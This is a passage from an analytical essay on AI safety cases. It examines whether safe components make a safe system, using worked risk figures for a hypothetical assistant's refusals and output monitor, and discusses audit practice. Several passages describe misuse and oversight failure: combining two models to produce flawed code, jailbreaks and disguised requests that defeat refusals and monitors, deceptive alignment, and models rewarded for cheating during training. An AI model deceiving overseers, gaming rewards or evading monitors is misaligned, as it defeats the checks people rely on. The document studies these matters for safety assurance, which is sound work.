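The conflict may remain even if an author adopts Guide 51's definition of harm, which doesn't cover a loss of privacy. Some users who know about the logs may not ask about suicidal thoughts or an embarrassing symptom, and their health may suffer as a result. Habli also warns against safety measures that unjustly limit personal freedom, and wants developers to consider such wrongs whether or not they count as safety problems.

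On the focal reading, the monitoring can be safe with respect to weapons but not with respect to privacy. Someone has to weigh one end against the other before calling it safe without qualification. Habli wants the people affected, or representatives they trust, to take part in such decisions. He also presents an argument whose top claim is that the benefits, the remaining tolerable risk and the tolerable limits on people's autonomy are distributed equitably. That claim is partly about fairness, which goes beyond freedom from intolerable risk.

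### What a list of harms leaves out

A practical reply is that each safety case can fix its own end by listing the harms it covers, so that "safe" always refers to that list. This has a precedent in engineering. According to Ladkin, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson defines safety as freedom from accidents or losses, and people must specify what they count as a loss. The assistant's list might include deaths and serious injuries from weapons or wrong medical advice, and the exposure of private conversations.

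This reply is enough to defend the focal reading, which requires one central item in each safety case, but not the same item in every case. But it means that authors can't freely copy claims from one case to another. For example, a supplier may have shown that its data are "safe" with respect to privacy and copyright without considering weapons.

The list still doesn't determine how much privacy to give up for better detection, or whose risk matters most. Ladkin notes that people typically agree on what counts as a loss, and mostly measure losses in numbers, such as deaths or money. The dispute over systemic harms suggests that agreement will be harder to reach for AI. Counting exposed conversations also doesn't measure how much harm each exposure causes.

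A safety case can't list a harm that nobody has thought of. Young (2025) argues in *What is Harm?* that harm can't be completely specified. If that is right, every claim about the listed harms could be true while the assistant hurts people in some other way. The list could include "any other serious injury", but it is hard to gather evidence about a harm that nobody has described.

The company that writes the list of harms may also benefit from keeping it short. Harding and Kirk-Giannini worry that a definition of AI safety limited to future catastrophes would let developers talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. A company could do something similar by listing only the harms its assistant is unlikely to cause. An auditor who checked each claim against that list would find nothing wrong, so the company needs to justify its choice of harms as well as its claims about them.

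## Whether safe parts make a safe system

Suppose the company has justified its list of harms, and each of its four teams has good evidence that its own component of the online assistant is safe with respect to every harm on the list. A short argument then seems to finish the safety case:

1. Every component of the assistant is safe.
2. A system whose components are all safe is itself safe.
3. Therefore the assistant is safe.

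The argument is sound if "safe" keeps the right sense throughout and both premises are true, but meeting both conditions at once is hard.

### Two faults in one argument

One possible fault is the fallacy of composition, which means inferring that a whole has a property because each of its parts has it. The inference works for some properties, such as being made of steel, but not for others. A machine can be heavy even though all its parts are light.

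The other possible fault is equivocation, which Scotus's test exposed in the argument about the filtered training data. The two faults often occur together. A careful definition of "safe" can remove an equivocation, but the fallacy of composition can remain even if every word in the argument is clear.

The argument has a different fault depending on what "safe" means for a component. It could mean that the component meets its own team's standard, for example that the filter removed the weapons instructions. Or it could mean, as in the single definition of "safe", that the component stays within its share of the tolerable risk.

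| Meaning of a "safe" component | Premise 1 | Premise 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets its team's standard, in both premises | The teams' evidence supports it | False, because such parts can combine badly | Fallacy of composition |
| Meets its team's standard in premise 1, stays within its limit in premise 2 | The teams' evidence supports it | True | Equivocation, so the conclusion doesn't follow |
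| Stays within its limit, in both premises | Needs an analysis of the whole system | True by definition | Sound, if the analysis is right |

The argument is sound on the third reading, but all the difficulty moves to the first premise. Setting the limits requires knowing how the components affect one another, which the short argument seemed to make unnecessary.

### When every part passes the same test

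Safe components can make an unsafe system even when they are all of one kind, rather than as different as data, models and monitors. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, measured how often language models could produce computer code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B each succeeded at most about 3 per cent of the time alone, but 43 per cent of the time when used together.

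Claude was safe because it nearly always refused, and Llama because it mostly lacked the skill. But the same test applies to each model and to the pair, which is how often an attempt at misuse succeeds. "Safe" can therefore mean the same thing throughout this example, and the second premise is still false.

The size of the effect varied a lot. Claude 3 Opus and the smaller Llama 2 13B together succeeded only 4 per cent of the time. Another AI model, GPT-4, judged the results, and the programming tasks were synthetic, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, grading errors are unlikely to explain a rise from 3 to 43 per cent.

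Jones and colleagues stress that the stronger model never has to produce anything malicious. The second model also needn't belong to the same company. A user could take harmless answers from the online assistant and use them with an outside model, and the company's own tests would show nothing wrong. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) notes that the boundary between a system and its environment is often hard to define firmly. If an author draws that boundary around the company's own software, the safety case won't cover this kind of misuse.

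*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves mathematically that safe AI agents can form an unsafe system. The agents can ask to run other programs, some of which are dangerous. A system is unsafe if any agent in it ever requests a dangerous program. An agent is "safe in isolation" if a system containing only that agent is safe on every input, so "safe" has the same definition for one agent as for several. The proof constructs two agents that are each safe in isolation but unsafe together. One never requests anything, and the other always halts when it runs alone.

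Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a similar result about capabilities. Suppose one tool can read patients' medical records but can't send anything, and another can send email but can't read the records. Neither can leak a record alone, but together they can. The smallest example needs three capabilities, the two that the parts have and the forbidden one they produce together. Spera concedes that the mathematical observation isn't new and security researchers have studied such combinations for decades.

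Spera examined 900 records of AI systems doing tasks with several tools to find out how common these dependencies are. In 42.6 per cent, some step needed two or more capabilities at once. The records came from public benchmarks of tool use, so the figure suggests that joint dependencies are common, but it isn't evidence that dangerous ones are.

In Spera's model, removing a capability from a safe system always leaves it safe. That is reasonable for tools that read records or send email, but removing a monitor can make a system more dangerous. The proof therefore covers capabilities that become dangerous in combination but not safeguards that fail together, which limits how far it applies to the online assistant.

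### Parts that work as specified

Safety engineers reached a similar conclusion by studying accidents. Leveson (2016), in *Engineering a Safer World*, argues that safety is a property of systems, not components, because many accidents come from interactions among parts that all work as specified.

The Mars Polar Lander is one of the book's main examples. When the spacecraft unfolded its legs during its descent to Mars, the movement produced a spurious signal, which was normal and expected. But the landing software's engineers had been told that such a signal meant the craft had touched down, so the software treated it as a landing and shut down the engines too early. The craft crashed even though the legs and the software had both met their requirements.

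"Meets its requirements" means the same thing for the legs and the software, so this accident is another failure of composition without equivocation. An engineer who knew nothing about the legs would have had no reason to call the software's response to the signal a mistake. In hindsight, it is fair to object that the software was never safe, because a safe landing program would have ignored the signal, but this judges the software by what the whole spacecraft needed.

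*Engineering a Safer World* calls such events component interaction accidents, as opposed to component failure accidents. Making the parts more reliable doesn't prevent interaction accidents. A more reliable version of the same landing software would have shut the engines down just as early.

Extra safety equipment can cause an accident. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes a near meltdown at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966. Engineers had installed a piece of zirconium as an additional safety feature. It broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

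A safe system doesn't imply safe parts either. Engineers can build a safe system from unreliable parts if they design it so that a failed part leaves the system in a safe state. Leveson concludes that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety".

Claims about components can still be useful. *Unsafe at any AUC* comes close to dismissing them, but only those that lack a context of use, which it calls "merely technical artifice". Leveson's own method produces requirements for components. Engineers first identify the hazards of the whole system and then work out constraints on how its parts behave and interact. For the lander, one constraint is that the descent engines must stay on until the craft reaches the surface, and an engineer can check the landing software against it. The argument that safe parts make a safe system goes in the opposite direction, starting with whatever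 each team happened to test.

### Mistakes in real safety cases

*A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) gives some evidence of how often these fallacies occur in safety cases. The researchers found eight publicly available safety arguments and chose three that people without expert knowledge could follow. Two of the researchers read each argument separately, noted any reasoning they thought faulty, and then agreed on a combined list.

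The first safety case was for a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly with less vertical distance between them. The second was for storing radioactive waste in a clay formation in Switzerland, and the third was for managing the airspace of many European countries as a whole.

| Safety case | Material reviewed | All fallacies | Fallacious use of language | Composition |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reduced vertical separation | 9 pages of diagrams | 29 | 4 | 0 |
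| Radioactive waste | 22 pages of text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole airspace | 2 pages of diagrams | 14 | 6 | 2 |

Ten of the 45 fallacies concerned language, but that category included other misleading or ambiguous wording as well as equivocation. The study also doesn't show how common any fallacy is in safety cases generally, because the sample was small, both of the aviation cases were preliminary, and about half of the 29 fallacies in the first repeated a single bad inference.

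In the case about vertical separation, the reviewers each found two passages with ambiguous language, but they didn't pick any of the same passages. A reader who takes a word in one sense may not notice that it has another. This is a reason to have more than one person audit a claim that something is "safe", and to ask each to write down what they think the word means.

Both reviewers found the same two fallacies of composition in the case for the whole airspace. Its top claim was that "the airspace is safe". One argument for this claim covered the geographic areas one by one, and the other relied on the rules for the whole airspace. Neither addressed interactions between areas, such as a controller handing an aircraft over to a colleague in the next area. Controllers could break the rules at the borders even if they followed them within every area.

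Greenwell and colleagues then listed 33 fallacies likely to occur in safety arguments. They put equivocation among the linguistic fallacies and composition under "omission of key evidence". Under this classification, an author can repair a fallacy of composition by adding the missing evidence.

Air traffic control shows what evidence might support an argument that safe parts make a safe system. According to Dulac and colleagues, it is as safe as it is because its designers deliberately divided the airspace into sectors, strictly limited how the sectors interact, and carefully controlled the hand-offs between them. The distance between aircraft also gives controllers time to correct mistakes. Anyone who could show that the hand-offs keep aircraft apart would have a much better argument that safe sectors make a safe airspace.

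Finding fallacies by hand takes expertise that few people have. In *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016) looked for ways to detect them with software. Ambiguity may be among the harder fallacies to detect automatically, given how little two trained reviewers agreed about it.

### An argument that works

An argument about a whole system can succeed even if "safe" means something different for each component. The author has to replace the word with its meaning in each case and add premises that connect the components to the system's risk.

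Suppose the online assistant receives 10 million requests a month, of which 100 seek serious harm. The model complies with 2 of these. In a separate test with the model's refusals turned off, the monitor flags 90 of the 100 harmful answers, and whatever it flags doesn't reach the user. The company has also justified a tolerable level of one harmful answer a month, on average, getting through. The author could argue as follows:

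1. At most 100 requests a month seek serious harm.
2. The model complies with at most 2 per cent of them.
3. The monitor blocks at least 90 per cent of the harmful answers that the model gives.
4. The assistant contributes to serious harm only through harmful answers that reach a user.
5. An average of one such answer a month is tolerable.
6. Therefore the assistant's risk of contributing to serious harm is tolerable, since 100 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.2.

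The first three premises state what "safe" means for the deployment context, the model and the monitoring. They don't share a definition, and the argument doesn't need one.

The training data don't appear because their main effect is already part of the second premise. A test of the model's answers reflects what the model learned, so a separate deduction for the filter would count its effect twice. The filter is still a useful backup, because a model that never learned how to make a nerve agent may be unable to help even if someone finds a jailbreak that the testers missed.

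The third premise needs more evidence than the monitor's test provides. The test covered answers to all 100 harmful requests, but the premise is about the 2 that the model answers. If the model and the monitor fail independently, the monitor will catch 90 per cent of those answers, and an average of 0.2 will get through. But a disguised request might fool both, in which case 2 could get through. Or the monitor might be especially good at recognising the answers that the model gives, in which case none would get through. The two test results are compatible with anything from 0 to 2 harmful answers getting through, and the tolerable level is 1.

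The company could support the premise directly by testing the monitor on harmful answers that the model gave despite its training to refuse. This takes work, because if the model complies with 2 per cent of harmful requests, collecting 100 such answers takes about 5,000 requests.

The fourth premise is the weakest. It is false if somebody can combine the assistant's harmless answers with another model, as Jones and colleagues did with Claude and Llama. The author would then have to either limit the conclusion to harm from the assistant's own answers or assess how much such combinations add to the risk. The short argument about safe components has no such premise for a reader to challenge.

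### How much one component contributes

The same figures show why nobody can measure a component's contribution to safety from that component alone. The table assumes that the failures are independent.

| Safeguards in operation | Harmful answers that reach users each month |
|---|---:|
| None | 100 |
| Monitor only | 10 |
| Model's refusals only | 2 |
| Both | 0.2 |

Without the refusals, the monitor stops 90 harmful answers a month. With them, it stops only 1.8, because the model has already refused nearly everything. If the monitor and the refusals always fail on the same requests, the monitor stops none. Someone could therefore describe the same monitor as essential or as nearly useless. The figure of 90 applies if a jailbreak that defeats all the refusals spreads online, and the figure of 1.8 applies in an ordinary month.

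A safe system can also contain a component that looks unsafe. Imagine a model that never refuses anything, paired with a monitor that misses one harmful answer in 1,000. On average, 0.1 harmful answers would get through each month, half as many as with the careful model and the weaker monitor.

The result also depends on who uses the assistant. If 10,000 of the 10 million requests sought serious harm, an average of 20 harmful answers a month would get through, or up to 200 without the assumption of independence. This could happen with no change to the data, the model, the monitor or the terms of use, and every test result for them would still be correct. Only the first premise would be false. An author who had called the context safe because the terms forbid misuse would have no obvious reason to revise that claim.

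Real accidents depend on circumstances in the same way. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. *Engineering a Safer World* reports that a sister ship had sailed to Zeebrugge with its bow doors open a few years earlier and arrived without incident. The *Herald*'s speed, the shallow water and the undivided car deck all contributed to the disaster.

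### Contracts between components

Assume-guarantee reasoning, a method from computer science, is a systematic way to state linking premises. An engineer writes a contract for each component, stating what the component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. Before combining two components, the engineer checks that each one's assumptions follow from the other's guarantees or from known facts about the setting.

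A contract for the Mars Polar Lander's software might have guaranteed that the engines would stay on until landing, assuming that a touchdown signal occurred only on the ground. The legs were not guaranteed to meet that assumption, so checking the contract against the legs' design would have revealed the mismatch. But the check would have helped only if someone had written the assumption down, and engineers who thought they knew what the signal meant might not have recognised it as an assumption.

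For the online assistant, the monitor's contract might guarantee a 90 per cent detection rate, assuming that answers are in English. If the developer then releases a model that also answers in Welsh, the assumption fails even though the monitor is unchanged. An auditor can use the contract to see what to check after the update.

Contracts also expose circular arguments like the one about the chemistry teachers. Computer scientists can sometimes justify such an argument step by step. If both components start out correctly, and each keeps its guarantee for one more step whenever the other has kept its own so far, neither can be the first to fail. The argument about the teachers doesn't meet the first condition, because the model was permissive and the sign-up was open from the first day.

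Contracts are simplest when guarantees are absolute. If one component never does something, another can rely on that. Guarantees of 98 and 90 per cent are harder to combine, because the result depends on how the failures overlap. A monitor's contract would have to give its detection rate for the harmful answers of the particular model it monitors.

Spera objects that contracts address a different problem. In his proof, two components are dangerous together even though neither breaks its guarantee. An engineer could reply by adding to the contract for the tool that reads medical records an assumption that nothing connected to it can send data outside the hospital. The email tool would then violate the contract. This reply works if the engineer thinks of the assumption and controls what people connect, but nobody has that control when a user combines two companies' models at home.

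Suppliers in older industries already provide something like a contract with parts that go into other companies' products. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) recommends that AI developers do the same by giving customers a safety case for the model. This would come with "safety application conditions", which set out the assumptions behind the safety claim and the duties of the company building the product. The paper cites similar documents under IEC 61508, the car industry's ISO 26262 and the railway standard EN 50129. It also recommends that developers provide a reliability analysis, so that the customer can estimate how often the other safeguards will have to deal with the model's failures.

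A developer could avoid such conditions by showing that its model is so well aligned that it can't cause harm in any setting. According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, no known safety case does this. The results with Claude and Llama suggest that alignment alone wouldn't prevent misuse.

### Combining scores automatically

*Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) proposes a framework to automate the whole process. The Composable Assurance Framework stores each claim about a component as a software-readable record of the property, its value, how it was measured, the evidence and the conditions under which the claim holds. It then uses rules to calculate new records as developers turn data into models and models into systems. Before release, an automatic gate checks the results against the company's safety policy.

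The framework uses different senses of "safe" for the data and the model. A data set either is or isn't free of personal information. After training, Zhao replaces this property with the model's resistance to memorisation, which has a value from 0 to 1, because training creates a new risk that the model will memorise its data. Using separate properties avoids equivocation between the claim about the data and the claim about the model.

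But the first value doesn't determine the second. Zhao suggests measuring resistance with attacks designed to reveal whether a given record was in the training data, so the model's score comes from a new test and not from a calculation on what was recorded about the data. The rule is useful for identifying the developer's next question, but it doesn't derive the model's safety from the data's safety.

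Other rules calculate a new value from old ones. Zhao considers two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 that vote on an answer, and suggests a "conservative" rule that gives the combination the lower score, 0.6. If a score is the share of deliberately altered pictures that a model classifies correctly, the combination's real score depends on how their votes are combined and on whether the models make mistakes on the same pictures.

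| When the combination is right | Lowest possible score | Score if mistakes are independent | Highest possible score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Only when both models are right | 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| When at least one model is right | 0.8 | 0.92 | 1.0 |

The minimum rule gives the best possible result when both models have to be right, so it is optimistic rather than conservative. It is too pessimistic when only one has to be right.

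Majority voting can also do worse than the least accurate model in the group. Suppose three models classify ten pictures. The first and second make the same mistakes on pictures 1 and 2, the first and third on pictures 3 and 4, and the second and third on pictures 5 and 6. All three are right about the other four. Each model is right about six pictures, but the majority is right about only four.

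For the online assistant, the minimum rule errs in the other direction. The model refuses 98 per cent of harmful requests and the monitor catches 90 per cent of harmful answers, so the rule gives 90 per cent. At that rate, 10 harmful answers a month would get through, but at most 2 can. Zhao allows for other rules, such as a weighted average. Whichever rule the developer chooses is a linking premise and needs evidence about how the components fail together.

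Zhao uses a weighted average for a chatbot that looks up documents before it answers. A collection of 8,000 documents with an accuracy of 0.95 gains 2,000 new ones with an accuracy of 0.80, and the weighted average correctly gives 0.92 for the whole collection. But users won't necessarily ask about the documents in proportion to their number. If half their questions concerned the new documents, the average accuracy of the documents they relied on would be 0.875.

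The rule for calling the chatbot "truthful" has a more serious problem. Zhao's formula states that if the claim of truthfulness is valid, then tests have verified that the data are accurate and that the chatbot retrieves the right documents. This makes the two conditions necessary for truthfulness, but the release gate requires sufficient conditions, because passing the tests has to establish that the chatbot is truthful. A chatbot could retrieve an accurate leaflet about a medicine and still get the dose wrong in its answer. The gate tests the part that writes the answers only for resistance to jailbreaks.

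Inferring truthfulness from its necessary conditions is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Greenwell and colleagues thought formal fallacies were unlikely in safety arguments because people could check purely deductive arguments by machine, so they left this fallacy off their list. But if Zhao's formula and gate are read literally, the machine's check would itself contain the fallacy.

Zhao may have intended the formula as a definition in which the two conditions are enough for truthfulness. The argument would then be valid but have a false premise, as the leaflet shows. An author could improve it by adding that the chatbot's answers agree with the documents it retrieves and that those documents cover what users ask.

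The framework partly makes up for such gaps by testing the whole chatbot in use. In Zhao's illustration, software checks a sample of 1,000 live answers and finds that the rate of factual errors has risen from 2 to 5 per cent, probably because users have begun asking about topics that the documents don't cover well. The policy requires a rate below 3 per cent, and the company's software automatically restores the previous version if the rate exceeds 4 per cent. The records for the individual components could all still be correct, so the live test detects a failure that the rules for combining them would miss. However, it detects the failure only after users have received the wrong answers, which may be acceptable for minor factual errors but not for instructions for making a nerve agent.

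## Writing and auditing claims that a component is safe

Software can check a claim only if the claim is precise enough to test. "The training data are safe" is hard for either software or a human auditor to test, because each team that reads it may interpret "safe" differently. The author can replace "safe" in such claims, use it with one definition throughout, or use it only for the whole system.

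### Replacing the word

Clause 4 of ISO/IEC Guide 51 advises against using "safe" and "safety" as descriptive adjectives when they add no useful information, partly because readers are likely to take them as a promise that there is no risk. It recommends naming the objective instead wherever possible, for example "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", "protective impedance device" instead of "safety impedance", and "slip resistant floor-covering" instead of "safe floor-covering".

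Replacing "safe" with another word is an improvement only if the new word narrows down what could go wrong. The floor covering is the best of these examples because "slip resistant" names a hazard, and an engineer can test for it by measuring how well a shoe grips a wet sample. "Protective" is nearly as vague as "safe", since a cyclist's helmet and a welder's protect against different things.

The four sub-claims about the online assistant might become:

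- The training data are free of usable instructions for making weapons.
- The model refuses requests for such instructions, even after a user rewords them.
- The monitor blocks such instructions if the model gives them anyway.
- Only permitted users can reach the assistant.

An auditor now knows what would make each claim false, and nobody will read them as a promise that the assistant can't hurt people. But the claims are absolute, whereas "safe" allowed for some tolerable risk. If the monitor misses a single answer, the claim about it is false.

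They are also no longer connected to the risk of the whole system. A slip-resistant floor can still give off poisonous fumes, and all four claims could be true of an assistant that gives fatal advice about medicines. This is a reason to keep "safe" somewhere in the safety case, which clause 4 allows. In a top claim, the word also conveys that somebody has judged the remaining risk tolerable. ISO/IEC themselves keep it in the term "inherently safe design", which they define as changing a product's design or operation to eliminate hazards or reduce risks.

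### Keeping the word under one definition

An author who wants to keep the word for components can use the single definition, on which a component is safe if it stays within its limit and the limits together keep the system's risk tolerable. Each claim then has to state the harm and the limit. With the figures from the worked argument about the assistant, and an invented limit for the data, the claims might read:

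- With respect to weapons, the training data are safe: at most five documents with usable instructions remain after filtering.
- With respect to weapons, the model is safe: it complies with at most 2 per cent of harmful requests.
- With respect to weapons, the monitoring is safe: it blocks at least 90 per cent of the harmful answers that the model gives.
- With respect to weapons, the deployment context is safe: at most 100 requests a month seek serious harm.

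Readers can now see that a claim is unfinished if it leaves out the harm or the limit. The company also has to divide up the tolerable risk before its teams start testing, so the teams must talk to one another. Readers without technical training can tell from the word "safe" that 2 per cent is a good result.

The limit on the data is the hardest to justify, since nobody knows how much risk five leftover documents add. People also tend to quote only the first half of sentences like these, such as "The model is safe," and leave out the limit, which is too long for a headline.

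Under the single definition, a model can also stop being safe without changing. Suppose harmful requests rise from 100 a month to 1,000. If the model still complies with 2 per cent and the monitor still blocks 90 per cent of the resulting answers, two harmful answers a month get through, and the tolerable level is one. If the company responds by lowering the model's limit to 1 per cent, the claim that the model is safe becomes false. This use of the word is defensible, because a lock that is good enough for a village may not be good enough for a city. But an auditor who hears that the model is no longer safe will probably look for a change in the model and find none.

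### Keeping the word for the system

The author can instead use "safe" only in the top claim, as defined in Guide 51, and state a property and a threshold for each component, with a premise linking them to the top claim.

| Component | Property and threshold | Linking premise |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Two independent searches find no usable instructions for making a nerve agent | A model trained from scratch on these data can't supply such instructions unless they are in its prompt |
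| Model | It complies with at most 2 per cent of harmful test requests | The test requests resemble the harmful requests that users send |
| Monitoring | It blocks at least 90 per cent of the harmful answers that the model gives | The monitor reads every answer before the user does |
| Deployment context | At most 100 requests a month seek serious harm | People can use the model only through the company's website |

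If harmful requests rise to 1,000 a month, only the claim about the deployment context becomes false, so the auditor can see where the change happened. "Safe" appears only once, so its meaning can't change between the premises and the conclusion.

The result is longer and harder to read. A board member who has to approve the release may just want to know whether the monitor works well. The thresholds can also suggest more precision than the evidence supports. For instance, the company can only estimate how many of 10 million requests come from users seeking to cause serious harm, so it should give a range.

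This version seems the best of the three for the argument itself, because an auditor has to be able to tell which claim has failed. A summary for managers could still call components safe under the single definition, provided that it includes the limits. Plain objectives also make good labels, since "weapons-filtered data" is more informative than "safe data".

### Claims in current AI safety cases

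Lee and colleagues define a claim as a true or false statement about a property of a particular object. One of their sample claims, "The aircraft control system is acceptably safe", names an object, but the reader has to find out which property "acceptably safe" refers to. Another, "the model cannot perform X harmful capability", names both once the author fills in X.

Their template sorts claims into three types, which they expect to overlap: assertion-based, constraint-based and capability-based. They want a shared classification because two teams may mean substantially different things by "robustness claim". The same could happen with "safe", and giving two teams' claims the same type wouldn't fix it unless the teams also shared a definition.

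Some authors avoid the word "safe" even in the top-level claim. Feakins and colleagues quote Clymer and colleagues, who define a safety case as reasoned grounds for thinking that significant harm is improbable when people use a system in a given setting. Feakins and colleagues also criticise a claim from a later template, "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", because evidence supports it directly, with no argument in between. The wording is also a problem, because no amount of testing can establish that a system poses no risk.

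The case study by Feakins and colleagues puts two hazardous events beneath its top goal of avoiding catastrophe. In one, the model passes on material relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The other is deceptive alignment, in which, roughly, a model only appears to share its developers' goals. Researchers define deceptive alignment in more than one way, so the diagram includes two published definitions, and the author must choose one. An author who wanted to call a component safe could likewise list definitions of "safe" and choose one.

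Claims about all four kinds of component appear under the CBRN goal. The X marks a figure for the author to fill in.

| Component | Claim in the case study, shortened | Suggested evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Steps taken before pretraining limit the model's ability to output CBRN content | After filtering, X per cent fewer harmful outputs than earlier models |
| Model | Post-training techniques limit the output of CBRN content that the model has learned | Training on human feedback limits such output by X per cent |
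| Monitoring | Effective monitoring after deployment detects CBRN output | Monitoring of outputs achieves an X per cent control rate |
| Deployment context | Verification limits malicious actors' access | Users without verification get limited access, and only identified organisations can fine-tune the model |

Feakins and colleagues object to dividing up a safety case, but their objection doesn't extend to claims about components. They place each of these claims under a particular hazard, so the claim is about the component's contribution to controlling that hazard, not about whether the component is safe.

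However, the goals above these claims state that the hazard is "sufficiently controlled" and that developers have put "sufficient controls" in place at each stage, and "sufficient" needs a threshold as much as "safe" does. The suggested evidence about the training data doesn't supply one. A 90 per cent fall is reassuring if earlier models gave ten harmful answers a month, but alarming if they gave 10,000. A new model also differs from earlier ones in more than its data, so the filter may not have caused the fall. O'Brien and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing models trained with and without the filter.

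Habli and colleagues apply "safe" mainly to the AI system. The claim in their proposed argument is that the system is "sufficiently safe throughout its entire operational life", and the safety case's author has to support it both inside and outside the operating context the system was designed for. One part of the argument is called the "General-Purpose AI Model Safety Argument", although they write in a footnote that such a model can't produce harm on its own. The name and the footnote are consistent if that part concerns the model's contribution to the risk of a larger system, as it would on the focal reading.

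One of their examples comes close to giving each component its own property and threshold. A satellite carries a neural network that looks for wildfires in its images and alerts a ground station. Engineers identified two hazards and wrote requirements for each:

- Emergency services may miss a fire. The service must therefore locate a fire to within 200 metres, report it within three hours of its start, and identify 95 per cent of the active fires that the satellite's instrument captures in the area.
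- A false alert may send crews to the wrong place. The service must therefore raise no more false alerts than the existing one, which averages 52 a month.

A tester could check these requirements without knowing what anyone means by "safe", and each is tied to a specific hazard, so its purpose is clear. They still need a linking premise about how many fires the satellite's instrument can capture, because the 95 per cent applies only to captured fires, and a fire under thick cloud might not be among them.

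### Safety cases for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some of its behaviour. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

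A safety case of this kind covers an activity, the training run, rather than a product. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines don't cover deployment inside or outside the company. A finding that a run was safe would therefore be little evidence that the resulting model is safe to release, because release may bring millions of customers that the model didn't have during the run.

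Data, monitoring and context all matter in these guidelines, but for different reasons than in the example safety case. OpenAI wants developers to clean their data sets to help avoid rewarding models for cheating. This is separate from removing dangerous chemistry, and doing either one doesn't accomplish the other. The monitoring should have high recall, catching nearly all misaligned actions, and an alert should be able to pause the run. For the context, OpenAI recommends letting versions of the model from the run attack the sandbox, to find gaps and close them.

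An author can't copy the claim "the data are safe" from a safety case for the training run into one for the finished assistant. The author would have to rework the claim, starting from the harm that the new case covers.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company had begun to use safety cases by November 2026. At each stage, OpenAI evaluates whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what the model can reach. It relies heavily on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of the model's alignment, and more on alignment and system-level controls as access widens. A weakness in the sandbox could therefore be decisive during training but matter much less at a later stage.

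### The Five Safes

Statistical agencies have judged protections jointly for about two decades, and they call each of them safe. The Five Safes is a framework that began at the UK's Office for National Statistics in the early 2000s. Agencies use it to decide how researchers may work with confidential records, such as tax returns or hospital data. It has five headings:

- Safe projects: is this an appropriate use of the data?
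- Safe people: will these researchers use the data properly?
- Safe settings: does the place where they work prevent unauthorised use?
- Safe data: how easily could somebody identify a person from the records?
- Safe outputs: could the published results give anyone away?

Felix Ritchie, who developed the framework, and his colleagues treat each heading as a scale an agency can adjust rather than a standard every part must meet. If anyone can download a file, the agency controls neither the people nor the setting, so nearly all the protection has to be in the data. If trained researchers work in a locked facility and staff check their results, the records can be much more detailed. Data that an agency accepts as "safe data" in the locked facility might be disastrous on a public website.

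In this framework, "safe data" names a question, and the agency judges the whole arrangement. Nobody has to claim that any part is safe by itself, so nobody infers that the whole is safe because its parts are.

Chris Culnane, Benjamin Rubinstein and David Watts objected in 2020 that the framework uses the idea of safety without giving agencies any way to favor strong technical protections over weak ones. They also complained that it treats the risk of identifying people as fixed and doesn't require agencies to reassess it. That risk can grow, for example when somebody publishes another data set that makes the first easier to decode. Agencies can always repeat their assessment, but nothing in the framework's five headings prompts them to.

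An AI safety case could use headings like "Safe data" without harm, as long as the claims under each heading named properties and thresholds and the argument used only those claims. The headings would cause a problem if someone ticked all five and treated the ticks as premises.

### Questions for an auditor

Lee and colleagues describe a "validator" that government bodies or accredited outsiders could use to examine a safety case. It might check whether the case is complete and consistent, whether the evidence is authentic and whether controls remain effective over time. These checks are of little use if the auditor misunderstands the claims. A sensible start is to ask each team to state which property it means without using the word "safe", because if a team can't do this, nobody can say what evidence would support its claim.

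The auditor can then ask whether the evidence is the right type. Lee and colleagues list seven families of evidence, including empirical tests, expert judgement, formal methods and data from systems in use. For the online assistant, a search of the documents is good evidence about what the training data contain, but only the company's records can show where the data came from. Sign-up records and usage logs are evidence about the deployment context. A test of the model is poor evidence that the data contain no medical records, since a model can learn from a record without repeating it.

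Test results may not be enough even when they are of the right type. Feakins and colleagues point out that engineers don't call an aircraft safe merely because it doesn't crash in tests. They also rely on design decisions made throughout its development to reduce the chance of harm. An auditor of an AI system might ask for records of such decisions, including ones developers made before training began.

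Another question is whether the company tested the configuration that people use, with the same model version, tools and safeguards. The configuration also includes people's habits. Habli and colleagues describe intensive care wards where nurses are supposed to have a written prescription before they give a drug. In an emergency, or when the doctor is too busy, the doctor may give the order verbally and write the prescription later. An AI system that engineers had tested only against the written procedure might delay an urgent treatment.

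The auditor also needs to know whether anyone has argued for the linking premises, because a diagram can connect two boxes with an arrow even when no one has argued for the connection. Habli and colleagues mark some connections in their diagrams with a black square, which refers to a separate argument about how confident a reader can be in that connection. One such argument concerns whether the engineers have identified all the hazardous scenarios. An auditor could ask for an argument of this kind wherever a claim about a component supports a claim about the system.

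Finally, the auditor should ask which claims the company will re-examine when a component changes. A company can work much of this out in advance, as in this table for the online assistant.

| Change | Claims to test again | Linking premise to check |
|---|---|---|
| The company connects a search engine | The model's rate of compliance and the monitor's rate of detection | What the search engine can put in the model's prompt |
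| The company opens the assistant to everyone | The number of harmful requests | Whether the test requests still resemble what users send |
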